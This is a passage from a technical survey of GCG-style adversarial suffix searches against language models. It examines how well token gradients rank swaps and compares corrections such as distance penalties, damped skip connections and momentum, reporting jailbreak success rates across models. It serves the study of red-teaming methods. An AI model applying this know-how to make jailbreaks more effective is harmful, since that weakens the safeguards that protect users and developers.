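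A sampler also can't avoid the remainder simply by favoring short moves. Du and colleagues analysed a version of their sampler that accepts every proposal and uses a step size to control how heavily it penalizes distance. For distributions whose log-probability is quadratic, they proved that the sampler's errors vanish as the step size approaches zero. But they also proved that the time it needs to produce representative samples then grows exponentially. Every other token is some distance away, so a sampler with a very small step size almost never leaves the current one.

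## How well the gradient ranks swaps, and what it adds to random choice

The bound on the remainder limits how wrong a linear estimate can be, but we can learn how wrong the estimates usually are only by experiment. Researchers have computed the exact losses of swaps and compared the true order with the gradient's order. They have also run similar searches with and without the gradient. The results seem to conflict, because the gradient's ranking is almost worthless by the usual measures, yet on Llama-2 GCG succeeded nearly twice as often as a search that picked its swaps at random. This is partly because the measures depend very little on which tokens reach GCG's shortlist. A search that tests many swaps per step can also benefit from a very slight advantage over random choice.

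### Testing every token in the vocabulary

Wang and colleagues tested the ranking most exhaustively. They took 20 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, added a string of adjustable tokens to each, and picked four random positions in each string. At each of these 80 positions, they tried every token in the vocabulary and computed the exact loss. This required 80 × 32,000 = 2.56 million forward passes for each of Llama-2, Mistral and Vicuna, and more than ten million for Llama-3, which has 128,256 tokens. The results gave them the true order of all the swaps at each position to compare with the one-hot gradient's order.

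They compared the two orders by rank-biased overlap. For each depth $d$, let $A_d$ be the share of tokens that the first $d$ places of the two lists have in common. Rank-biased overlap is a weighted average of these shares:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

The parameter $p$ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how quickly the weights fall with depth. As $p$ approaches 1, the weights become equal, and for a finite list the measure becomes the plain average of the shares. For example, the lists (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) agree on the first item, on one of the first two and on all three, so the shares are 1, 1/2 and 1. Their average is 0.83, compared with 1 for two identical lists.

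Wang and colleagues obtained these scores against the true order:

| Model | Gradient order | Random order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.517 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.506 | 0.50 |
| Vicuna-v1.5 | 0.507 | 0.50 |
| Mistral-v0.3 | 0.503 | 0.498 |

They cite earlier work on image attacks, where the same measure typically exceeded 0.90. They conclude that token gradients improve only marginally on random selection.

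### A score that barely depends on the shortlist

The random scores indicate how the measure weighted the list. On average, the first $d$ places of two random orders of $N$ tokens share a fraction $d/N$ of their tokens. This fraction rises steadily from almost 0 at the top to 1 at the bottom, so its unweighted average is one half. Weights that favoured the top would make the average much lower. Dragnev, in *Average Rank-Biased Overlap between independent rankings*, simulated random orders of 1,000 items and found average scores of about 0.005 for $p = 0.8$ and up to 0.097 for $p = 0.99$. With 32,000 tokens, even $p = 0.99$ would give random orders a score of only about 0.003.

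A random score of 0.50 therefore means that all depths had nearly the same weight. Wang and colleagues say the measure emphasizes higher ranks, which is true of rank-biased overlap in general, but they don't state the value of $p$. It may have been a software default. PyPI's *Rank-biased Overlap (RBO)*, a Python package, gives 0.833 for the three-item example above when the user sets no $p$, so it weights all depths equally. PyTerrier's *Rank Biased Overlap (RBO)* uses 0.99 by default.

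When all depths are weighted equally, the first 256 make up 0.8% of the score for a vocabulary of 32,000 and 0.2% for Llama-3. If a gradient ranked the 256 best tokens in exactly the right order and all the others in random order, GCG would have a perfect shortlist, but the overlap would be only about 0.535, or 0.511 for Llama-3.

Llama-2's score of 0.506 is lower than 0.535, but its gradient could still be very useful for choosing a shortlist. A shortlist containing about a fifth of the 256 best tokens, with all other tokens in random order, would give the same score, whereas a random shortlist would contain less than 1% of them. But a faint correlation spread evenly over all 32,000 tokens would also give 0.506, and the shortlist would then be hardly better than a random one. Llama-3's score of 0.517 is higher than a perfect shortlist alone could produce, so at least some of the agreement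 must come from tokens further down the list, which GCG never uses.

Wang and colleagues' result shows that the gradient ranks the whole vocabulary very badly. To judge GCG, we also need to know how good the shortlisted tokens are compared with the rest, and whether their order within the shortlist matters.

### Order within the shortlist

In the 2026 revision of *Faster-GCG*, Li and colleagues looked only inside the shortlist. They ran GCG with a single adjustable token and a shortlist of 64. Every ten steps, for 100 steps, they recorded each shortlisted token's place in the gradient's order and its place by actual loss, which gave 640 pairs of ranks. They summarized the agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient:

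$$\rho_c = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } (x-y)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{Var}(y) + (\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $x$ is a token's rank by gradient, $y$ is its rank by actual loss, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are their averages. The denominator is what the average squared difference between $x$ and $y$ would be if the ranks were uncorrelated. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for none and −1 for a complete reversal. It is designed to penalize measurements that rise and fall together but differ in level or spread. The two sets of ranks can't differ in these ways, because both number the same 64 tokens from 1 to 64, so the coefficient equals the ordinary correlation between them.

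Li and colleagues found a value of 0.044. This is hard to tell from zero, because chance alone would typically produce values of about 0.04 in either direction even if the 640 pairs were independent. The pairs may also amount to fewer than 640 independent observations. With only one token to change, the search can soon be moving among the same few tokens, and some of the ten lists would then largely repeat each other.

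The shortlist could still be better than the rest of the vocabulary even with a concordance near zero. All 64 tokens have scores close to the most negative in the vocabulary, so their linear estimates differ much less than those of two random tokens. Remainders of the same size can therefore completely scramble the order within the shortlist while leaving some difference between the shortlist and everything else. It is also unclear how well the result for one adjustable token applies to the usual 20.

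Li and colleagues also tested whether GCG would do better if it favoured the top of its shortlist instead of drawing from it evenly. With 32 tokens shortlisted at each position, they raised the top-ranked token's chance from 3% to about 29%, with chances falling quickly down the list. They also made the search skip any prompt it had already tested. On Llama-2, the average final loss went from 0.350 to 0.347 and the success rate from 58.2% to 59.2%, but this small gain may have come from skipping repeats. Favouring the top of the list was worthwhile only after they added a distance penalty to the scores, which also raised the concordance to 0.285.

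### Where the helpful swaps are

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) collected swaps that had helped and checked how the gradient had ranked them. Their task was feature visualization, which means searching for an input that strongly activates some part of a neural network to learn what that part responds to. They used directions in the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, had learned these directions by reconstructing the vectors from a few active components at a time. One direction is active for text about magnets, and another for words such as "bit" and "little". GCG can search for text that activates a direction by minimizing the negative of the activation instead of the target loss.

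Cardoso and colleagues had run GCG on six prompts in parallel for each of 50 directions, and they went back to the best and the worst of the six. At the prompts recorded during those runs, they drew 64 new swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient scores. They kept the swaps that improved on the recorded prompt and counted them by gradient rank. These swaps were spread almost evenly over the 1,024 ranks, so a token near the bottom was about as likely to help as one near the top. An accurate gradient would have ranked most of the helpful swaps near the top.

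Cardoso and colleagues found a different pattern when they added up the gains instead of counting the swaps, with the highest ranks accounting for a disproportionate share of the total. They conclude that the gradient is noisy but occasionally ranks an exceptionally good swap near the top.

They also drew tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary, and helpful swaps were more common at the better gradient ranks. This is the most direct evidence that the shortlist is useful, because every rank was equally likely to be tried.

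These histograms are compatible with a concordance of 0.044. A rank correlation weights all ranks equally, so a few outstanding tokens at the top hardly affect it if the rest are in random order. It seems harder to explain why Li and colleagues gained so little by favouring the top of their list. But their shortlist had only 32 tokens, equal to the first 3% of the list that Cardoso and colleagues used. All 32 may fall within the part of the ranking where the large gains are, with no useful order among them.

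The difference in task may matter too. Some of the directions respond almost entirely to one particular token, so inserting that token brings nearly all the possible gain in a single swap. Such swaps may be rare with a target loss, but we don't have the same histograms for a target loss on an aligned model.

### How a slight advantage pays off

Suppose that 0.5% of all swaps would lower the loss, and that the gradient's only contribution is a shortlist in which 1% would. These rates are invented, but they show how a search can benefit from a poor ranking. If a fraction $h$ of the available swaps help, a random batch of $B$ contains at least one helpful swap with probability

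$$1 - (1-h)^B$$

| Swaps tested per step | Random swaps ($h$ = 0.5%) | Shortlisted swaps ($h$ = 1%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 27% | 47% |
| 512 | 92% | 99% |

With 64 candidates, the gradient's shortlist nearly doubles the share of steps that make progress compared with random choice, although 99 of every 100 shortlisted swaps still don't help. With 512 candidates, a random batch nearly always contains a helpful swap, so the shortlist seems to add little.

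But GCG keeps the best swap in the batch, and the best of five helpful swaps is usually better than the best of two or three. Suppose the gains from helpful swaps follow an exponential distribution, so that most are small and a few are large. With 512 candidates, using the gradient instead of random choice then raises the expected gain per step from about 1.5 to 2.2 times the average helpful swap's gain, an increase of more than 40%. With 64 candidates, the expected gain rises from 0.30 to 0.55 times that average, or more than 80%. A larger batch therefore makes up for some of the gradient's weakness, but it also reduces the gradient's percentage improvement over random choice.

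An advantage of this size would not show up in the overlap scores. At a rate of 1%, a shortlist of 256 tokens contains two or three helpful tokens, while a random selection would contain one or two. Moving one more helpful token into the shortlist changes the overlap across a vocabulary of 32,000 by far less than 0.001.

### GCG against random swaps

To find out what the gradient contributes to a search, one has to take it out and leave the exact evaluations in place. Wang and colleagues did this with a search they call Greedy Random. At each step it draws replacement tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, computes their exact losses and keeps the best. They ran it and GCG on 200 harmful requests, with a language model judging whether the reply complied. On Mistral and Vicuna, both searches succeeded on at least 98.5% of the requests within 500 steps, so these models reveal nothing about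 the gradient. The success rates on the other two were:

| Search | Llama-2, 500 steps | Llama-2, 1,000 steps | Llama-3, 500 steps | Llama-3, 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 53.5% | 63.5% | 44.5% | 59.0% |
| Random swaps | 28.0% | 37.5% | 33.5% | 47.0% |

For the same number of steps, GCG did better on both models. At 500 steps the difference is 25.5 percentage points on Llama-2 and 11 on Llama-3. The Llama-2 gap is much too large for chance to explain. A difference of only a few points would mean little, because chance variation of that size is normal with 200 requests, and Wang and colleagues give the 1,000-step result for GCG on Llama-2 as 63.5% in one table and 69.5% in another.

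The gradient's ranking had higher overlap scores with the true order on Llama-3 than on Llama-2, but the gradient helped the search more on Llama-2. This is further reason to doubt that agreement over the whole vocabulary determines how much the gradient helps the search.

The gap may also overstate the value of the gradient. From Wang and colleagues' description, the random search seems to fix one position and sample replacements only there, whereas GCG spreads its candidates over all positions. AutoPrompt has the same restriction and did far worse than GCG, so a random search over all positions might have narrowed the gap. The restriction probably hurt the random search less than it hurt AutoPrompt, since draws from a whole vocabulary seldom repeat.

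#### Allowing for time

A gradient also takes time to compute. Wang and colleagues found that a GCG step took 85% longer than a step with random swaps, so random search could take about 925 steps in the time GCG takes 500. Their closest comparison is between GCG after 500 steps and random swaps after 1,000, which gives random search slightly more time. GCG is still well ahead on Llama-2, with 53.5% against 37.5%. On Llama-3, random search leads with 47.0% against 44.5%, but the difference is too small to be meaningful.

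The random search gained 9.5 points on Llama-2 and 13.5 on Llama-3 when it ran for 1,000 steps instead of 500. If every doubling gained as much, it would need about 3,200 steps on Llama-2 and 900 on Llama-3 to match 500 steps of GCG. This is a crude estimate from two measurements per model, but it suggests that the gradient saved more computation than it used on Llama-2 and about as much as it used on Llama-3.

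The 85% depends on the set-up. Each step needs one backward pass however many candidates the search tests, so that pass's share of the time should shrink as the batch grows. Li and colleagues timed 500 steps at 7 minutes with 64 candidates and 49 minutes with 512. The 448 extra candidates therefore add about 5 seconds per step, or 11 milliseconds each. At that rate, the gradient and everything else take only about 0.12 seconds per step, which lengthens a step by about 17% with 64 candidates and 2% with 512. These figures are rough because the timings are in whole minutes, but they suggest that Wang and colleagues used fewer candidates or slower gradient code. They also suggest that the fairer comparison for GCG with 512 candidates is at an equal number of steps, where GCG won on both models.

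#### When the gradient made no difference

Wang and colleagues also ran both searches within a method they call functional homotopy, which first trains the model towards compliance and saves copies along the way. The search begins on a copy that complies easily. The prompt it finds becomes the starting point for a copy closer to the original, and this repeats until the search reaches the original model. After 1,000 steps, the success rates on Llama-2 were 99.5% with random swaps and 99.0% with gradient shortlists. On Llama-3, they were 76.5% with random swaps and 77.5% with gradient shortlists.

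GCG's 12-point advantage on Llama-3 after 1,000 ordinary steps had shrunk to one point. On Llama-2, both rates are too close to 100% to show much difference, but on Llama-3 there was plenty of room for one. So the gradient's value depends on more than the model. It may matter mostly when the search starts from a poor prompt, where helpful swaps are presumably rare, and much less when each stage starts close to a solution.

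*May I have your Attention?* (2025) examines why GCG fails against SecAlign, a defence that trains models to ignore instructions an attacker has hidden in their input. The paper argues that the gradients of GCG's usual loss add no significant value to the optimization. Even if this is right for SecAlign, it may not hold for ordinary chat models. Wang and colleagues' Llama-2 results suggest that the gradient helps at least sometimes.

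### Shortlists from a predicted gradient

Ciosek and colleagues replaced GCG's exact gradient with a prediction and got nearly the same success rates, which raises the question of how accurate a shortlist needs to be. They trained the predictor on 16,640 examples, which were prompts from GCG runs on 80 requests and variants of those prompts with one token changed at random. On JailbreakBench, a second set of test requests, the exact and predicted gradients both gave success rates of 21% on Llama-2-7B and 0% on Qwen3-4B. On Qwen2.5-3B, the predicted gradient gave 69% and the exact gradient 60%, a difference within the margin of error for 100 requests.

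The same team used predicted gradients in another kind of attack, which changes the input vectors directly and never has to produce real tokens. Here the prediction performed much worse. With ten steps of projected gradient descent on HarmBench, these were the success rates:

| Model | Exact gradient | Predicted gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.6% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.1% | 18.7% |
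| Llama-2-7B | 49.3% | 15.4% |

In this attack the gradient determines the move and, unlike in GCG, no exact evaluation corrects it. Ciosek and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate from step to step. The comparison with GCG is approximate because each attack had its own predictor.

In a one-step version of the continuous attack on Qwen2.5-3B, the cosine between the predicted and exact gradients was between 0.33 and 0.43. The predicted gradient had the right sign in about 60% to 65% of its entries, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper doesn't report these figures for GCG's predictor. If that predictor was about as accurate, GCG's shortlists remained useful even though most of the detail in the gradient was lost.

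Perhaps most of the detail was useless. Every search in this experiment had the same target, a short opening phrase agreeing to the request. Some tokens may make that opening more likely after almost any request, and a predictor trained on many requests could learn to favour them. If so, the useful part of the gradient would be a fairly stable preference for certain tokens, and the local slope at the current prompt would matter much less. A simple test is to give GCG the same shortlist for every request, made up of tokens that helped in earlier runs.

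Another explanation is that the searches, which ran for only 25 steps with 10 adjustable tokens, were too short or too easy for the quality of the shortlist to matter. A GCG run with random shortlists would help test this. The closest available comparison is Wang and colleagues' random search, but it ran for 500 steps or more and used a different judge.

Predicting the gradient also made the search 1.5 to 3 times as fast, which means the backward pass took up a large part of each step. The same was true in Wang and colleagues' set-up, but not in Li and colleagues'.

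### Candidates from the model's own predictions

Random swaps are a weak baseline, because most tokens make no sense where they land. A search without gradients can do better by drawing replacements from the model's next-token probabilities, which a single forward pass gives for every position. Cardoso and colleagues call this a logit-swap, after the logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. The probabilities favour tokens that fit the text so far, regardless of the search's goal, so the search then uses exact evaluation to find which of them help.

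Cardoso and colleagues drew 64 swaps this way at each recorded prompt in their rank experiment and looked up the gradient ranks of those that helped. A disproportionate number were among the best-ranked tokens. Helpful swaps were spread almost evenly through the middle of the ranking, with a second cluster at the very bottom, among the tokens predicted to do the most harm. Most tokens in this cluster were punctuation and formatting. For these swaps, the remainder must have been large enough to reverse the sign of the linear estimate, and GCG would never have shortlisted them.

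This histogram is harder to interpret than the one for uniform draws, because the number of helpful swaps at a given rank depends both on how often swaps there help and on how often the model proposes them. The model often proposes common tokens such as punctuation, and these may also get extreme gradient scores in either direction, perhaps because of how their embeddings are arranged. The two clusters could therefore appear even if a swap's gradient rank were unrelated to whether it helped. Cardoso and colleagues think that the gradient favours certain common tokens more than chance would suggest and systematically undervalues others. Whatever caused the clusters, many helpful swaps lay outside any shortlist that GCG would make.

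They tested BEAST, an earlier attack method, as a complete search based on the model's own predictions. BEAST is a beam search that builds prompts from left to right. It extends each partial prompt with several tokens drawn from the model's probabilities and keeps the extensions with the lowest loss. The forward pass that scores a prompt also gives the probabilities for its next token, so the search needs no backward pass.

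On 486 directions in Gemma 2 2B, with runs of about 80 seconds each, GCG reached the higher activation on 56.4% and BEAST on 43.6%. GCG was stronger for directions in the early layers, and BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones. So BEAST came fairly close to GCG even though it used no gradient and could not revise tokens it had already placed. Feature visualization may suit BEAST particularly well, since the directions come from ordinary text and are likely to respond to plausible wording. Plausible tokens may help less when searching for a prompt that elicits a reply the model has learned to refuse.

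At each step, ADAPT, the method that Cardoso and colleagues propose, chooses at random, with equal odds, between gradient-guided swaps and logit-swaps. It outperformed GCG on 70.4% of the directions and BEAST on 84.0%. These gains can't all be attributed to the mixture, because ADAPT also uses a beam search to find its starting prompts and maintains several separate groups of prompts. The mixture plausibly helps because, when the linear estimate for a good swap has the wrong sign, the swap can reach the candidate set only by a route that doesn't depend on the gradient.

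## Corrections to the estimate and what they reveal

Researchers have tried several ways to correct the linear estimate or avoid using it. Their results help explain why the estimate fails, because removing a source of error should improve the search only if that error was making the search worse. This reasoning holds only if the correction changes nothing else and the searches with and without it use the same amount of computation. Few published comparisons meet both conditions.

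### Penalizing distant tokens

Since the remainder can grow with the square of the distance, a search might do better if it trusted the gradient less for distant tokens. In Faster-GCG, Li and colleagues add a penalty to each token's score:

$$\hat{s}_i = s_i + \lambda \lVert W[i] - W[a] \rVert$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 10$, the penalty raised the rank correlation from 0.044 to 0.285, which still accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the ranks.

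The penalty is a crude correction because it grows in proportion to the distance, not its square, and it lowers a distant token's rank even when the remainder would reduce the loss. The improvement suggests that remainders in these searches were mostly positive, which is plausible because most changes to a partly optimized prompt make it worse. Some of the improvement may also come from the penalty offsetting the inner product's bias toward long embeddings.

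Li and colleagues tested the penalty on Llama-2 together with their two other changes, favouring the top of the shortlist and skipping repeats. Each search evaluated 64 candidates per step:

| Distance penalty | Favours top of list | Skips tested prompts | Average loss | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | No | 0.350 | 58.2% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.309 | 63.9% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.347 | 59.2% |
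| Yes | Yes | No | 0.563 | 42.2% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.268 | 66.0% |

The table doesn't show how much of the drop from 0.350 to 0.309 came from the penalty, because that search also skipped prompts it had already tested, and there is no row for either change alone. In the published pseudocode, the search picks its shortlist by the plain gradient and uses the penalty only to reorder it. If the search draws evenly from the shortlist, the order makes no difference. So if the program follows the pseudocode, the penalty had no effect in the second row, and skipping repeats produced the whole gain.

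The third and fifth rows differ only in the penalty, so they are the best evidence of its effect. The penalty lowered the loss from 0.347 to 0.268, far more than the 0.006 or so that Li and colleagues attribute to chance. A weaker penalty ($\lambda = 3$) gave 0.317 and a stronger one ($\lambda = 30$) gave 0.307. But these results only show that the penalty helps a search that favours the top of its list. Such a search must also skip prompts it has already tested. When it didn't, the loss was 0.563, much worse than plain GCG, probably because the search kept returning to the same few prompts.

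With 512 candidates per step, the advantage almost disappeared. GCG reached a loss of 0.247 and Faster-GCG 0.244. Faster-GCG came close to that loss with only 64 candidates. On Llama-2, then, errors in ordering the shortlist seem to explain much of the computation GCG needs but little of its final loss.

The gain at 64 candidates also appeared on newer models. For the same number of evaluations, Faster-GCG's loss was about 20% lower than GCG's on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-4B, 12% lower on Qwen3-4B and 8% lower on Gemma-3-4B. The effect on success rates was smaller. On Qwen3.5-4B, released in February 2026, the rate rose only from 77.9% to 78.7%.

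An independent test was much less favourable to Faster-GCG. *Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI agents designed new search algorithms, compares 33 published methods on five models with equal compute. The target was a string of ten random tokens, so the searches did not have to overcome a refusal. GCG ranked 8th by average loss, and the 2024 version of Faster-GCG ranked 23rd. One possible reason is that the penalty has a fixed weight, while the gradient's size varies with the model, the target and the stage of the search. A weight that suits one task could make the penalty much larger than the gradient in another.

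To find glitch tokens, Wu and colleagues used a cutoff of 32 neighbours instead of a penalty, and tested the best eight exactly. For the same number of tests, they found about 10% more glitch tokens than the best earlier detectors. But those detectors look for unusual patterns in the embeddings and don't use this kind of gradient search, so we can't tell from the comparison what the cutoff contributed.

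### Conflicting paths through the network

Another correction changes how the gradient travels back through the model. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, each with two blocks. A block contains a residual module, which is either an attention module (it moves information between positions) or a small network that processes each position separately. The block adds the module's output to its input:

$$z_{m+1} = z_m + R_m(z_m)$$

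Here $z_m$ is the input to block $m$ and $R_m$ is its residual module. A skip connection carries the input unchanged to the next block, so the gradient at the block's input is the sum of the gradient that comes back through the skip connection and the gradient that comes back through the module.

*Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (Li, Guo et al., 2024) compared these parts during GCG runs on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Their cosine similarity, averaged over 100 examples, was negative in most blocks, so they partly cancelled each other out.

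The total can be unreliable when its parts nearly cancel. Suppose the skip connection contributes −10 to a token's score and the module contributes +9, for a total of −1. If the module's part grows by 20% on the way to the new token, the total changes sign, to +0.8. Halving the module's part gives −10 + 4.5 = −5.5, and the same 20% growth moves that total to −4.6. The halved version is no longer the true derivative of the loss, but it may better predict the effect of a full token swap.

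*Skip Connections Matter* (2020) introduced the idea to make attacks on one image classifier work on another. During the backward pass, the method multiplies the gradient through each block's module by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so a path through $k$ modules keeps only $\gamma^k$ of its weight. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a path through ten modules keeps about a thousandth. The search then ranks tokens mainly by paths that pass through few modules.

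With $\gamma = 0.5$, Li, Guo and colleagues raised the share of requests for which Llama-2-7B-Chat produced the exact target from 54% to 72%, and the attack success rate from 38% to 62%. Exact matches also rose from 37% to 52% on Llama-2-13B-Chat, from 73% to 93% on Mistral-7B and from 60% to 75% on Phi-3-Mini. The damped Llama-2 searches tested only 20 candidates per step but did better than ordinary GCG with 512, which reached 60% on the 7B model. Unlike the distance penalty, damping therefore achieved a result that evaluating many more candidates did not.

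When they damped the skip connections instead, both rates fell to zero. This control is severe because the damping again compounds over 64 blocks and favours paths through almost every module, but it still shows that the search depends on the gradient from the skip connections.

They also ran a causal check. They changed one random token in an optimized prompt and recorded what the skip connection and the module carried in each block. Then they reran the original prompt, replaced one of these values with the one recorded from the changed prompt, and measured the change in loss. Replacing the skip connection's value changed the loss much more than replacing the module's, which they take as evidence that the effect of changing a token travels mainly along the skip connections.

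The check doesn't quite establish this. A skip connection carries the embedding plus everything earlier modules have added, while a module's output is only one more addition. Replacing the sum would probably have the larger effect, because it is the larger quantity, even if the gradients through the modules were accurate. A more direct test would compare the damped gradient's ranking of tokens with the tokens' exact losses.

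In the same work, Li, Guo and colleagues also took the gradient with respect to the vectors at one layer, changed the prompt's tokens at random, and used the new vectors at that layer to predict the loss. After the 14th layer, these linear predictions had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the true losses. So a linear estimate works fairly well once we know how a swap has changed the vectors halfway through the network. Much of the error seems to arise between the embeddings and the middle layers. But finding the middle-layer vectors takes half a forward pass per swap, which is too much computation to repeat for the whole vocabulary.

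#### Later tests of the damped gradient

These results date from 2024, and the cosines come only from a model released in 2023. *Claudini* repeats the comparison of searches, though not the cosine measurement. It gives these average losses at equal compute, before and after automatic tuning of each method's settings:

| Model | GCG | Damped | GCG, tuned | Damped, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
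| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 4.05 | 5.32 | 2.47 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 4.38 | 3.55 | 4.38 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 2.15 | 1.68 | 2.05 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 2.15 | 2.72 | 2.61 |
| Average | 4.43 | 3.23 | 3.26 | 2.97 |

Before tuning, damping lowered the loss on four of the five models. But tuning GCG lowered its average loss by about as much as damping did. After tuning, the damped search had a much lower loss than GCG only on Qwen-2.5-7B, the model used for the tuning, and a higher loss on three of the others. Some of damping's original advantage may therefore have come from better settings, such as the number of candidates per step. None of these models is newer than 2024, so we don't know whether damping helps on current ones.

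Li, Guo and colleagues proposed a second change, which replaces the gradient at one middle-layer vector with a direction based on how far that vector has moved since the search began. Together, the two changes raised exact matches on Llama-2-7B-Chat to 87%. In *Claudini*, the second change alone did worse than GCG, with an average loss of 4.92. The combination did better, and after tuning, its average loss of 2.51 was the lowest of any published method.

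### Averaging several gradients

A gradient taken at the current token may depend heavily on details specific to that token. ARCA reduces this dependence by averaging gradients from several random tokens. The original ARCA work used 32 tokens, as does *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), a software library for comparing prompt searches.

A simple case shows how this can help. If the loss is quadratic, the average of the gradients at $k$ tokens equals the gradient at the average of their embeddings. For embeddings of length 1 at right angles to each other, the squared distance between two tokens is 2. The squared distance from the average of $k$ tokens to any other token is

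$$1 + \frac{1}{k}$$

With 32 tokens the squared distance is 1.03, so averaging roughly halves the bound on the remainder. Most of the benefit comes from the first few tokens, since four bring the squared distance down to 1.25. If the loss isn't quadratic, averaging can also cancel bumps in the loss that affect the slope at only one of the tokens. It can't remove errors that all the gradients share, and it still scores the whole vocabulary with a single vector.

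Averaging also leaves less computation for exact evaluations. By the usual estimate, a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes. Each gradient requires a forward and a backward pass, so computing 32 gradients takes as much computation as testing 96 candidates.

In *Claudini*, ARCA's average loss was 7.11, compared with 4.43 for GCG. AutoPrompt, which averaged 9.24, is a fairer comparison because it also changes one position at a time. ARCA's advantage over AutoPrompt comes entirely from the two Gemma models, where ARCA did far better than AutoPrompt and also beat GCG. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, ARCA did worse than AutoPrompt. ARCA's averaging may therefore remove an error that is large in some models and unimportant in others, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

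Averaging gradients over time takes less compute. MAC adds momentum to GCG, so each step combines the new gradient with those from earlier steps, without extra backward passes. This favours tokens that score well repeatedly, which could help if the useful part of the gradient is fairly stable from step to step. In *Claudini*, tuned MAC had an average loss of 2.74, against 3.26 for tuned GCG, and did better on four of the five models.

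Ben-Tov and Sharif tested MAC on newer models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemma-4-26B. They gave 14 methods the same compute budget, ranked them by loss in each run and averaged the ranks. MAC's average rank was about 3.5 and GCG's about 4.5. The difference is in the same direction as in *Claudini*, but it is smaller than the 1.48 ranks Ben-Tov and Sharif required for statistical significance.

After tuning, momentum lowered GCG's average loss in *Claudini* by 16%, damping by 9%, and damping combined with the middle-layer change by 23%. Errors in the gradient evidently hindered the search. These corrections remove only part of the error, so the remaining loss could come from the uncorrected part or from other difficulties.

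### Replacing the gradient

Ben-Tov and Sharif also ran something close to the missing test of GCG with random shortlists. They tested PAL, a variant of GCG that samples its candidates slightly differently, and RAL, which is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient. PAL had an average rank of about 3, GCG 4.5 and RAL 5. At equal compute, RAL was statistically indistinguishable from GCG even though it used no gradient information.

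The gradient still has some value. PAL beat RAL by about two ranks, a significant difference, and the two methods differ mainly in that PAL uses the gradient. RAL probably kept up with GCG because it tests only 32 candidates per step instead of 512, so it can take about 16 steps for each of GCG's. GCG's large batches may waste much of what it gains from the gradient. Because PAL tests 128 candidates per step and RAL tests 32, the two-rank gap is only a rough measure of what the gradient adds.

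Random proposals ignore both the target and the surrounding text. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion language model to propose tokens that fit the text. Such a model is trained to fill in missing tokens using the words on both sides, while an ordinary language model uses only the words before them. The search hides some positions, samples likely replacements from the diffusion model and fills any remaining gaps. As in GCG, it then computes the exact loss of the resulting prompts on the target model and keeps the best, but its shortlist doesn't depend on a linear estimate.

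Turbal and colleagues argue that GCG's linear estimate makes it fail on difficult targets, and they report a higher attack success rate for their method than for those they compared it with. But their search also begins from a different starting prompt and minimizes a different loss, which rewards natural wording and getting past a safety filter, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gradient error. The diffusion model could help mainly because natural text suits this loss.

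Proposing tokens that fit the text is not enough by itself to outperform gradient-guided search. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, BEAST and a similar beam search ranked below GCG. Their loss fell quickly and then levelled off, although they also stopped after using less than a tenth of the compute budget. Unlike the diffusion search, they can't revise earlier tokens. A test of whether diffusion proposals are better than gradient shortlists would have to give both searches the same loss and starting prompt, and count the diffusion model's computation toward the budget.

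## Relaxing the whole prompt and rounding it back to tokens

A search can let every position in the prompt vary continuously and lower the loss in many small steps. The gradient guides small steps well, as it does for images. But the search ends at vectors that no text produces, and rounding them to real tokens can raise the loss sharply. The error then comes from rounding rather than from estimating the effect of a full token swap.

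### A good mixture of two bad tokens

Most relaxations let a position hold a mixture of tokens, with weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1. The model's input is then the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings. Suppose a position has weight $1-t$ on token $a$ and $t$ on token $b$, and the target loss is

$$L(t) = 3 - 11.2\,t(1-t)$$

The loss is 3 at both tokens, so the target's probability is about 5%. At $t = 0.5$ the loss is 0.2, a probability of 82%. A search that starts at $t = 0.1$ follows a downward slope all the way to the even mixture, and every gradient it uses is correct. Rounding then moves the input to $a$ or $b$, and the loss returns to 3.

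The mixture can have such a low loss because it never appeared in training, so nothing tied the model's output there to its output at $a$ or $b$. If the loss were linear between the two tokens, the mixture's loss would be the average of theirs, and at least one token would have a loss as low as the mixture's. The gap of 2.8 therefore comes entirely from curvature, as does the remainder of a swap.

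Rounding also moves all positions at once, so their squared distances add up. For orthogonal embeddings of length 1, the squared distance from an even mixture of $k$ tokens to any one of them is $1 - 1/k$. With two tokens this is 0.5, compared with 2 for a single swap. Rounding 20 such positions together gives a total of 10, so for the same maximum curvature the error bound is five times that of a single swap.

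A continuous prompt can perform poorly even without rounding. In *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) optimized eight free vectors to match a picture according to CLIP, then passed them to Stable Diffusion, an image generator with the same text encoder. On one set of pictures, the generated images had a similarity score of 0.408 to the originals, compared with 0.697 for prompts of eight real tokens. The optimization had apparently fit the free vectors to quirks of the CLIP objective that were useless for generating an image.

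### Sampling from a softened distribution

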